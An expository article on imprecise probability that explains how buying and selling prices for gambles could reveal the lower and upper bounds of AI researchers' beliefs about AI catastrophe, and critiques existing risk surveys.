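# Eliciting imprecise probabilities of AI risk by asking researchers to accept or reject gambles

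## What a gamble question measures

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory in which a person's opinion about an event can be represented by a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Statisticians and philosophers developed it for questions on which the evidence is scarce, vague or conflicting. The risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is such a question, because there are no past cases to count and the arguments on either side depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

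A survey can ask each AI researcher for a single probability, or it can offer gambles and derive a lower and an upper bound from which ones the researcher accepts, rejects or cannot decide on. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti laid the foundation for the gamble method in *La prévision* (1937), which treats a person's probabilities as the odds they regard as fair. In 1961, the British statistician Cedric Smith loosened de Finetti's rules so that the two bounds can differ.

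### From a price to a probability

Let E be the event that AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity before 2050. A ticket on E pays 100 if E happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives E a probability of 5% has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 100 = 5 from the ticket, so she will buy it at a price of 3. At a price of 8 she would rather sell it, collecting 8 now and owing 100 if E happens. Because the ticket pays 100, its price can be read as a probability in percent.

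*Probabilism*, a text on the betting interpretation of belief, compares this procedure to weighing an object on a balance. The payoff corresponds to the standard kilogram, and the price at which the person switches from buying to selling corresponds to the reading on the scale.

De Finetti called that price the prevision, or fair price. *Updating with incomplete observations* (de Cooman and Zaffalon, 2003) defines it as the one number such that the person will buy at every lower price and sell at every higher price. This definition is demanding because it requires her to want to trade at every price except the fair price itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* states the underlying rule that if you are unwilling to buy a bet at some price, you must be happy to sell it at that price.

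De Finetti knew that real people cannot grade every belief exactly. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, quote a 1931 essay in which he admits to replacing his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who can. He thought physicists did much the same when they gave exact values to the quantities they measured. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, reported that almost everyone in the field felt some unease about always asking for the next decimal. For E, even whole percentages can be hard to justify, because a researcher who answers 5% may have no reason to offer against 4% or 8%.

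### Two prices instead of one

Smith kept the idea that the odds at which a person is prepared to bet show the strength of her belief, but held that the resulting probabilities lie within intervals instead of having precise values. The person buys a bet below one price and sells it above a higher price. Between the two prices, she may do neither. Peter Walley, another statistician, built a general theory on this idea in a 1991 book. It includes de Finetti's theory as the special case in which the two prices are equal.

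The theory also covers gambles other than tickets. A gamble is an uncertain payoff, positive or negative, that depends on which outcome occurs. A ticket on E is a gamble that pays either 100 or 0. Another gamble might pay 100 if E happens, pay 10 if AI kills at least a million people but fewer than a tenth of humanity, and cost its holder 1 otherwise.

The lower prevision of a gamble f, written $\underline{P}(f)$, is the highest price at which a person is willing to buy f. The upper prevision, $\overline{P}(f)$, is the lowest price at which she is willing to sell it. When f is a ticket on an event, dividing these prices by 100 gives the event's lower and upper probability. An imprecise probability is any description of belief that allows the two to differ.

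One equation connects buying and selling:

$$\overline{P}(f) = -\underline{P}(-f)$$

Here −f is the gamble f with every payoff reversed. If f is the ticket on E, then −f is the obligation to pay 100 if E happens. Suppose the researcher wants at least 15 to take on this obligation. Receiving 15 is the same as paying −15, so her highest buying price for −f is $\underline{P}(-f) = -15$. Taking on the obligation for 15 is the same transaction as selling the ticket for 15, since either way she gains 15 if E does not happen and loses 85 if it does. So $\overline{P}(f) = 15$, as the equation requires.

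A third way to word the same deal is to buy a ticket on "E does not happen" for 85, which also leaves her 15 up or 85 down. An upper probability of 15% for E is therefore the same as a lower probability of 85% for E not happening. A survey can use whichever wording its respondents find easiest to follow.

### Respondent B

Respondent B is an imaginary AI researcher who answers questions about the ticket on E. B buys at 2 or less and sells at 20 or more. At 5 and 10, B is undecided, neither accepting nor rejecting the offers to buy or sell.

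| Price | Buyer's result if E / if not E | Seller's result if E / if not E | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +98 / −2 | −98 / +2 | buys |
| 5 | +95 / −5 | −95 / +5 | undecided |
| 10 | +90 / −10 | −90 / +10 | undecided |
| 20 | +80 / −20 | −80 / +20 | sells |

B is willing to buy at 2 but not at 5, so B's lower probability for E is between 2% and 5%. By the same reasoning, B's upper probability is between 10% and 20%. The four prices cannot locate either bound more precisely. The distance between the bounds is therefore between 5 and 18 percentage points.

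The easiest mistake to make with such answers is to treat a refusal to buy at some price as an agreement to sell at that price. B refuses to buy at 5, so under de Finetti's rule B must be willing to sell at 5, and the probability is at most 5%. B also refuses to sell at 10, so B must be willing to buy at 10, and the probability is at least 10%. No number satisfies both conditions, and buying at 10 while selling at 5 would lose B 5 whether or not E happens. B agreed to neither trade. The contradiction comes entirely from the rule, and it disappears once a refusal to buy is no longer treated as an agreement to sell.

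B isn't indifferent either, because a person with a fair price is indifferent only at that price, and B is undecided at two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a test for telling indifference from indecision, which is that a small improvement ends indifference but need not end indecision. If the price drops from 5 to 4.90, someone who was exactly indifferent at 5 will buy, but B may well still hesitate.

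The same answers can be expressed as a set of probabilities. With only two outcomes, E or not E, a single number p, the probability of E, specifies a probability distribution. Buying at 2 has a non-negative expected payoff only if 100p − 2 ≥ 0, so p must be at least 2%. Selling at 20 requires 20 − 100p ≥ 0, so p must be at most 20%. The credal set is the set of all probability distributions that fit the gambles a person has accepted, and for B it runs from 2% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of this set as a committee in which every member has an exact opinion. At a price of 2, no member objects to buying. At 5, a member who believes 3% objects to buying and a member who believes 12% objects to selling, so the committee does neither. De Cooman and Zaffalon give the general result that if a person's bounds are coherent (they avoid sure loss and are as tight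 as the person's other answers imply), they are the lowest and highest expected payoffs over some set of distributions.

### An objection with 200 tickets

De Finetti disliked Smith's proposal. In 1962 he and the American statistician Leonard Savage answered it with an example that Vicig and Seidenfeld retell. A vendor offers 100 tickets on an event A, at prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and another 100 tickets against A at the same prices. Each ticket pays 100 if it wins. Someone with a fair price of 63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. She spends 2,719 and gains 3,581 if A happens and 981 if it does not. Someone with a buying price of 53 and a selling price of 73 buys only 53 tickets on A and 27 against, and gains 3,491 or 891, which is 90 less in either case.

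Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that a person with two prices has no reason to buy tickets that way. She is choosing a bundle of tickets, and she should reject any bundle that another one beats in every outcome. The vendor's prices also allow a sure profit, because the 50 cheapest tickets of each kind cost 2,550 together and are certain to return 5,000. The loss of 90 appears only because de Finetti and Savage had her judge each of the 200 tickets in isolation.

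This reply seems right, but it creates a problem for surveys. B is undecided about buying at 5 and about selling at 10. If both offers are open at once, B should take both, because together they bring in 5 with no risk. B's answers make sense only if B treats each question as a separate offer whose only alternative is to do nothing. Survey designers have to state this in the questionnaire, or a careful respondent will answer a different question from the one they intended.

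De Finetti and Savage's second complaint, which is harder to dismiss, was that a range reflects what an observer has failed to find out. If you know only a triangle's longest and shortest sides, you can put bounds on its area, but the triangle still has one definite area. On this view, B has an exact probability for E, and the questions have not revealed it. Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi insisted that a person may have no exact probability. The formal literature has room for both views. In *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022) note that one can read an interval as a list of possible values for a probability, or as a buying price and a selling price. They choose the prices because betting is central to their paper. That choice also suits a survey, because B's prices show what B will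 commit to, whether or not B has an exact probability.

B's answers may reflect more than belief, though. Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends single probabilities, objects that a person may refuse every bet that is not extremely favourable to her, and that such refusals reveal little about what she believes. A single number at least commits her to something. Mark Kaplan gives the usual answer, which is that a number someone names only under compulsion is false precision. Both points seem fair. Together they suggest giving more weight to B's purchase at 2 and sale at 20, which are commitments, than to the indecision at 5 and 10, which could come from an unsettled opinion or from reluctance to bet.

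### Ranges of other kinds

B's range of "2% to 20%" is not a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated from a sample by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. B has no sample, so the 95% figure does not apply to B's range, and B does not claim that a true probability of E lies inside it. More information also does not always narrow the range. The literature on imprecise probability includes well-known cases, called dilation, in which learning a fact widens a person's range.

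If B's indecision is sincere, a probability distribution over B's possible probabilities is the wrong description of it, because such a distribution averages to a single number. Suppose B thought every value from 2% to 20% equally likely. The average is 11%, so the ticket would be worth 11 to B, and B should buy it at 10. Giving more weight to the middle values, or to any others, can change the average but still produces only one, and a person who acts on one average cannot be without a preference at both 5 and 10.

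The spread of opinion in a group is also distinct from indecision within each person. Ten researchers whose exact probabilities for E are scattered between 2% and 20% disagree with one another, yet each knows which side of the ticket to take at nearly any price. If ten researchers all answered exactly as B did, they would agree completely, but none would have a settled view. The two situations are easy to confuse because a set of probabilities can describe both. Levi recommended such sets for committees whose members disagree, and then argued that one person can be in conflict with herself in the same way. A survey that collects one number from each researcher can measure their disagreement but cannot detect their indecision.

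### Two working assumptions

Reading a price as a probability assumes that value is linear in the payoff, so that twice the money is worth twice as much to the person. This fails for large sums. If the ticket paid 100,000 euros, selling it for 20,000 would put 80,000 at risk, and B might hold out for a higher price because B could not afford to lose. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008), in *Exchangeable Lower Previsions*, solve this by stating payoffs in units of "linear utility", but a survey cannot pay people in those units. It can instead use small stakes, such as a ticket that pays 100 cents. Vicig and Seidenfeld point out that capping all gains and losses at any level, however low, does not change which sets of prices are coherent, so the theory does not require large stakes.

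The other assumption is that someone will settle the bet. For de Cooman and colleagues, accepting a gamble means agreeing that the actual outcome will be determined and that the person will then receive the corresponding payoff. They require only that it be possible in principle to determine the outcome. This is easy to satisfy for a coin toss, but for E it means that in 2050 someone can count the dead, attribute the deaths to AI and pay B, and that B is alive to collect and still has a use for the money.

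## What surveys of AI researchers ask now

The large surveys of AI researchers involve no bets, so nothing has to be settled in 2050. Respondents just type a number or tick a box, which makes it practical to question thousands of people at once. But most survey forms don't let respondents give an answer like B's.

### A single number

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of these surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) analyses these replies.

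In the best-known question, respondents give the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they can type any number. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three versions, and each respondent receives one at random. The general version gives the cause as "future AI advances". A narrower version gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a deadline of 100 years to the general version.

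These outcomes all differ from event E. Humanity could lose power permanently without anyone dying, and a tenth of humanity could die while the survivors stay in control. E also has to happen before 2050. So a researcher who answers 5% here may price a ticket on E quite differently. AI Impacts says it does not know exactly which outcomes its respondents have in mind, and it sees some evidence that they put only a small part of the probability on literal extinction.

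*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general version in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. One of the two narrower versions also had a median of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%.

These medians are in the wrong order. Whenever the narrower event happens, the general one happens too, so a ticket on the narrower event can't be worth more. Someone who sells the general ticket at 5 and buys the narrower one at 10 is certain to lose at least 5. If the narrower event happens, the two payments of 100 cancel out, and if only the general event happens, she owes another 100. No respondent made this mistake, because each saw only one version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so either the wording affected some people's answers or the medians differ by chance, which can easily happen when most people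 answer in round numbers.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general version, the median was 10%, double the October 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts gets its addresses.

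In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania puts the quartiles from the survey's chart at 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

He may be right, but the chart would show a similar scatter if 1,580 people in B's position each typed the first number between 2 and 20 that came to mind. Some of the disagreement must be real, because the answers of 0% and 100% can't have come from people like B. In the middle half of the answers, between 1% and 25%, nobody can tell how much of the spread is disagreement and how much is arbitrary choice by people with no exact opinion. B's own range is nearly as wide as that middle half.

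The same problem appears in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reports the answers of 241 language models to the general AI Impacts question. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human researchers. Each model's figure is the mean of five runs, so the result doesn't show how much a model's answers varied between runs. The paper notes that other researchers have used language models' answers as stand-ins for people's. Anyone who did so here would greatly underestimate how much researchers disagree, and would still not learn how settled each researcher's opinion is.

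### Why a high answer rate does not show settled opinions

Critics have suggested that unconcerned researchers skip the questions about extinction, which would push the results up. AI Impacts replies that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in its 2023 survey answered it. People most often skipped the question about when machines will be able to do an AI researcher's job, and 90% still answered it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page.

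These figures are a good reply to the critics, but they are much weaker evidence about whether respondents had a number in mind before they saw the form. Respondents can only enter a number or leave a blank, and AI Impacts pays them about $50 to complete the survey, so someone with no exact opinion has good reason to type a plausible number. The 4% blank rate doesn't measure indecision either, since people may leave a blank because they can't choose a number, object to the question or are in a hurry.

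The probability people give can also depend heavily on the format in which they enter it. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that a typical answer of 5% reflects a belief in a tiny probability, since a person who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. It also knows of only one experiment with this result. Both replies seem reasonable as a defence of the median, but a format effect of that size is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 8%.

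When a survey offers ranges to tick, the respondent indicates only which range her number falls in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of this kind, in which the organisers of an event at Harvard put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience beforehand. The median answer was 40–60%. This has a lower and an upper end, like B's range, but the organisers chose the ends. Someone who believes exactly 50% and someone who is undecided between 40% and 60% tick the same box. On a finely divided form, B, whose opinion covers everything from 2% to 20%, would have to pick one of several boxes.

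### Questions about timing

AI Impacts also asks when various things will happen, in two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents receive a year and give the probability that the event happens by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, they receive a probability, such as 50%, and give the year. Each respondent gets the same format throughout, to reduce confusion. Both formats produce three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and then combine the curves.

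A wide spread between these years shows that a researcher is unsure when machines will outperform humans, but she may still have exact probabilities. Suppose she thinks machines have a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. She is very unsure when it will happen, but she has an exact price for every ticket, such as 10 for the one that expires in 2030, 50 for 2045 and 90 for 2090. B doesn't have an exact price. If AI Impacts asked B for the year by which E reaches a probability of 10%, B couldn't say whether that year comes before or after 2050, because B is undecided about a ticket with that deadline at a price of 10. To record B's opinion, the form would need to ask for two years for each probability or two probabilities for each year.

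Answers to timing questions hint that many opinions are unsettled. Portfolio reports that respondents to the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The survey defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet respondents who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2098. It's hard to see which occupations such machines couldn't take over for another 56 years. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, at about 69 years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a leading example of how much a question's wording matters.

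AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. If researchers have no settled date in mind, a small change of wording could move their answers a long way in either direction. Each answer could also be firm if researchers understand "task" and "occupation" quite differently, and group medians can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly instead of drawing a new sample each time. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI experts, "superforecasters" with a strong record in forecasting competitions, and members of the public. Many of its questions have the same form as those of AI Impacts. In the panel's eighth wave, for instance, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours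 or more. The year was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The ninth wave includes a question very close to event E. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how forecasters estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and of one on that scale that AI directly causes. Each forecaster's two answers can be checked against each other, because nobody can coherently give the AI catastrophe a higher probability than a catastrophe from any source over the same period. But each answer is a single probability, so a panelist like B could pass the check with 5% for the AI catastrophe and 9% for a catastrophe from any source, or with 15% and 25%, and neither pair would reveal that B had no firm view.

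*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each account for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. The uncertainty within individuals could be mistaken for a measure of indecision. The experts disagreed widely, for example, about whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

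But as with the timing questions, a forecaster can be very uncertain about the outcome and still have an exact price for every ticket. This distinction between uncertainty and imprecision matters most for yes-or-no events such as E, where a forecaster can give only one number because there is no range of years or quantities to spread the probability over.

One LEAP question also shows how easily a reader can mistake an answer for a probability. The institute described several scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the rapid one best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that exactly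 23 of 100 panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and that most of the others will choose a slower one, should answer 23% even if she thinks rapid progress has almost no chance. Questions about other people's answers are useful because they can be settled. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, has the same advantage.

### The MIT Delphi study

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read the reasons their peers gave and then revise their answers. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used it in late 2025 to question 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, with business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

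A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or, according to the trade publication IDM, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This threshold is far below that of event E, which requires roughly 800 million deaths. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. So the 10% can't be used as an estimate for E, or even for a disaster with many deaths.

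The experts could express more than the AI Impacts survey allows, because they spread their probability over a scale of severity from one (negligible) to five (catastrophic). IDM takes the spread as a sign that they were more uncertain about how large the harm would be than about whether it would occur. But the scale requires an exact probability for each level. If B put 60% on the lowest two levels, 30% on the next two and 10% on the highest, B would have given three precise probabilities, and might have no better reason for any of them than for a single price.

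A researcher who gives 5% in one round and 12% in the next may have been persuaded by a good argument, or she may have had no firm number to begin with, so that almost any argument would have moved her. The change alone doesn't distinguish the two. Letting researchers answer "undecided" in the opening round would help, because it would identify those who had no exact view before they read what their peers thought.

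### Respondents who did not give a number

One respondent to a 2021 survey gave an answer that looks very much like B's. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes. He describes it in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). Two questions concerned the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been, the first because of too little technical research on AI safety and the second because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 44 people who replied, 43 gave a number for each question, with medians of 20% for the first and 30% for the second.

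The remaining respondent answered [0.1, 0.5] to the question about research and [0.1, 0.9] to the question about AI systems, and called this a "conscientious semi-objection" in a comment. They apologised for not being very cooperative, but thought it would be even less cooperative not to reply. They explained that their probabilities were very unstable but seemed to stay within these ranges in practice. They also felt that something unhealthy happened when they tried to answer, and were much happier to say that the problem was one of the most valuable in the world to work on and too full of details to think about clearly.

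Bensinger left this person off the chart, which shows each respondent as one point, with the research question on the horizontal axis and the question about AI systems on the vertical axis. This person answered both questions with ranges, which can't be plotted as a single point. The ranges could have been drawn as a rectangle covering almost a third of the chart. Of the other 43 respondents' points, 27 lie inside this rectangle or on its edge.

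The ranges also show that this person's opinion was much less settled on the question about AI systems than on the one about research, because the range for AI systems is twice as wide. If the respondent had entered only the midpoints, this difference would have been lost, and the answers would have been 30% and 50%, the same as those of another researcher in the survey.

But these ranges describe how far the person's probability moves from one occasion to the next, which isn't quite the same as a lower and an upper probability. On any particular day her probability may have been exact, whereas a buying price and a selling price describe what someone will commit to now. The two may well be related, since a person who knows that her opinion will have changed by next week has a reason to hesitate today. We can't confirm this from the survey, because nobody offered the respondent a gamble.

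Others in the same survey had similar difficulties but still gave numbers. Bensinger notes that many called their probabilities uncertain or unstable. One respondent gave 68% and 63%, but said that a few more hours of thought or a different mood could easily shift the answers by tens of percentage points. Another gave 10% and 50%, but said they could adopt some worldviews that put the figures below 10% and others that put them much higher, and had no well-considered way to combine them. This is very close to a credal set, which can be described as a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion. The survey's chart shows these two people's answers in the same way as those of people with firm views.

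In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The highest estimates reported in Omni's summary of the poll, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who put the risk between 60% and 80%. Other respondents considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Some gave no estimate, saying that far too little is known to make one.

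Omni's wording, "between 60% and 80%", could mean that the three professors disagreed and gave different numbers, or that each was undecided and gave a range. The people who declined to estimate may still hold opinions that a gamble would reveal. If someone says only that too little is known, a reader can't tell whether she would sell a ticket at 90, which would put her upper probability at 90% or less, or refuse every offer, which would put her bounds at 0% and 100%.

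### Whether the numbers have any basis

Some critics make a more basic objection to all of these surveys, that the probabilities don't come from a grounded method. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in 2026 with a new preface. They observe that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would demand evidence and wouldn't be impressed by the number. They think people forget to demand evidence when the subject is AI, because most of the probabilities they meet elsewhere do come from some grounded method.

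Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count past cases, as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events and have been observed in the past, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, which is what the surveys collect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts can be worthwhile as research and may help companies. They object to their use in public policy, because a government that imposes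 burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them an explanation they could accept. In the preface they stress that the numbers are "not the result of a validated model or method".

They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and considers it extremely valuable.

In AI Impacts' reply to this kind of criticism, Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably not reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, every policy on AI, including doing nothing, already rests on guesses about the future. Where there is no trustworthy model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of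 whoever makes the decision.

Her point about worry seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't affect it, because researchers' answers only have to be sincere to show that many of them are worried. Her point about policy is less convincing as a defence of the exact figures. A minister may have to act on somebody's guess, but neither that need nor the surveys give the minister a reason to prefer 10% to 3%. Both sides would tell the minister not to rely on the precise number, so they disagree less than they seem to.

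Gambles would not supply the missing method. If B buys at 2 and sells at 20, the lower bound of 2% comes from B's judgement, just as another researcher's 5% comes from hers, and Narayanan and Kapoor could ask B for the same justification. But gambles can reduce how much a respondent has to claim. B would no longer have to name a probability that B can't defend, and readers would see how little B was willing to commit to. If most researchers turned out to have very wide ranges, their own answers would support the objection.

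### No survey with gambles so far

No published survey appears to have offered AI researchers gambles on AI risk and recorded which ones they accept, reject or can't decide on. So there are no results on how often researchers would be undecided, or at which prices.

The existing surveys give only weak evidence of how many researchers are undecided. One of Bensinger's 44 respondents, about 2%, gave a range on a form meant for single numbers. That probably far understates how many were undecided, since several others called their own numbers unstable but gave them anyway. The 4% of people who leave an AI Impacts question blank may be undecided or may have skipped it for some other reason. In Svenska Dagbladet's poll, enough respondents said too little is known for Omni to mention them, but the newspaper polled only 50 people and didn't select them at random from the field. Whoever runs the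 first gamble survey will have to choose its sample size and prices without knowing whether one researcher in twenty or one in two is undecided at a price of 5.

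## Writing a gamble on an event that may leave nobody to collect

To price a ticket on E, a researcher has to know exactly what would make it pay. Two people who expect the same future could give very different prices for a ticket on "AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity before 2050" if they read that description differently. The payoff also has to be worth something to the researcher if she wins, and it may not be after a large enough catastrophe.

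### Defining the event

The deadline is the easiest part to write. With a deadline of midnight on 31 December 2049 for the deaths, a pathogen that AI releases that November doesn't count if most of its victims die the following spring.

A gamble on AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 has to pay on a count of deaths that AI causes. It cannot use total deaths, because about 60 million people die each year from all causes, which will add up to more than a tenth of humanity well before 2050. It also cannot use a fall in world population, because births could offset hundreds of millions of deaths.

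In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a stricter threshold, under which at least 10% of the world's population must die within five years. The five-year window excludes slow disasters. If industries run by AI fatally poisoned 40 million people a year for 22 years, the 880 million deaths would be enough for E, but no five-year period would contain more than 200 million of them. If both tickets have the same deadline, a ticket on E is worth at least as much as a ticket on the five-year version.

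Some researchers worry less about deaths than about humanity losing control of its future, but loss of control is much harder to define. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues concede in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. People can agree on what a count of deaths means, although it leaves out some of what they fear.

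How a researcher reads the word "causes" could easily change her price more than the deadline or the threshold does. Suppose she gives a 3% chance to AI systems killing a tenth of humanity on their own initiative, and another 6% to terrorists doing so with a pathogen that an AI system designed for them. Her fair price is 3 if the terrorist attack doesn't count and 9 if it does. She may also wonder whether to count a war over AI chips fought with ordinary weapons. A workable rule is that AI causes a death if an AI system carries out or directs the action that leads to it, or gives people a means of killing that they couldn't have obtained without AI. This rule counts the pathogen but not the war. Other rules would also work, as long as every respondent reads the same one.

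Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how many terms this requires, even when a government agency measures the event. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner that real US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The bettors name the official data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will use the agency's third estimate, and a neutral arbiter will settle any dispute.

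No agency publishes statistics on deaths caused by AI, and there may be no agencies left after E. This makes the verdict on a gamble uncertain, and *Imprecise Probability I* points out that such uncertainty widens the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose a researcher gives 7% to a catastrophe that everyone would blame on AI and 6% to one whose cause people would dispute, and she has no idea how an arbiter would rule in the disputed cases. To be safe, she buys at 7 or less and sells at 13 or more. The gap comes entirely from her uncertainty about the arbiter, since her probabilities for the two catastrophes are exact.

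### When winning is worth little

A ticket that pays 100 if humans go extinct is useless to its holder, who can't collect if she wins. She shouldn't buy it at 1 even if she thinks extinction is almost certain. She can sell it at 1 without risk, since nobody will be left to demand the 100. Taking these answers at face value would put her probability between 0% and 1%, the same as for a colleague who finds the idea absurd.

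E is a less extreme case, because up to 90% of humanity could survive it. But a researcher may still expect money to be worth less to her after E, since she may be dead or the shops may be empty. Suppose her range for E is 4% to 40% and she values 100 after E at half what it's worth today. She'll buy at 2 or less and sell at 20 or more, exactly as B does, even though she thinks E is twice as likely as B does.

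The wait distorts prices too. Someone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere values 100 in 2050 at about 33 today. If she gives E a probability of 20%, she'll pay at most 6.5 for the ticket now. A simple fix is to have the price and the payoff change hands on the same day in 2050.

### Hypothetical payoffs and urns

A survey can ask respondents to suppose that the money will reach them and be worth as much as it is today. This adds no expense and doesn't require changing the event in the gamble. The survey can also ask them to suppose that a judge who knows all the facts will settle the gamble, which removes doubt about the verdict.

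The obvious weakness of unpaid gambles is that respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Some evidence suggests that unpaid answers are still useful. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) derived probability intervals from people's bets on the colour of a chip from a bag. On aggregate, these intervals were similar to the ones people stated directly, although the stated ones tended to be wider when people had plenty of information. But a bag of chips is easy to picture, and the result may not carry over to a gamble on the deaths of 800 million people.

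Asking a respondent to suppose that she will be alive to enjoy the prize can also mislead her. She may conclude that the catastrophe must be mild and consider only the milder versions of E when deciding whether to accept the gamble. If E is extinction, the supposition contradicts it. It's safer to stipulate how much the money is worth and say nothing about who survives.

Another format replaces the price with a comparison. The respondent chooses between a ticket that pays 100 if E happens and one that pays 100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe the standard version, in which the researcher looks for the number of red balls that makes the person indifferent. This again assumes that the person has a single probability for E, so a gamble survey would have to add "undecided" as an answer. B would prefer the ticket on E when the urn holds 2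 red balls, prefer the urn ticket when it holds 20, and be undecided at 5 and 10.

Urns have two real advantages. Both tickets pay the same prize, so it no longer matters whether twice the money is worth twice as much to the respondent. Both can also pay on the same date, so interest drops out. (Abdellaoui and colleagues also use partly unknown urns to separate belief from dislike of unknown odds.)

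But urns don't solve the collection problem, because the urn ticket can win in a world where nothing has gone wrong, while the ticket on E wins only after a catastrophe. A person who gives E a 10% probability and values money half as much after E will choose the urn as soon as it holds more than 5 red balls. If E is extinction, she'll choose an urn with even one red ball. So the urn question needs the same supposition about the value of money as the hypothetical ticket.

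### Bets on earlier events

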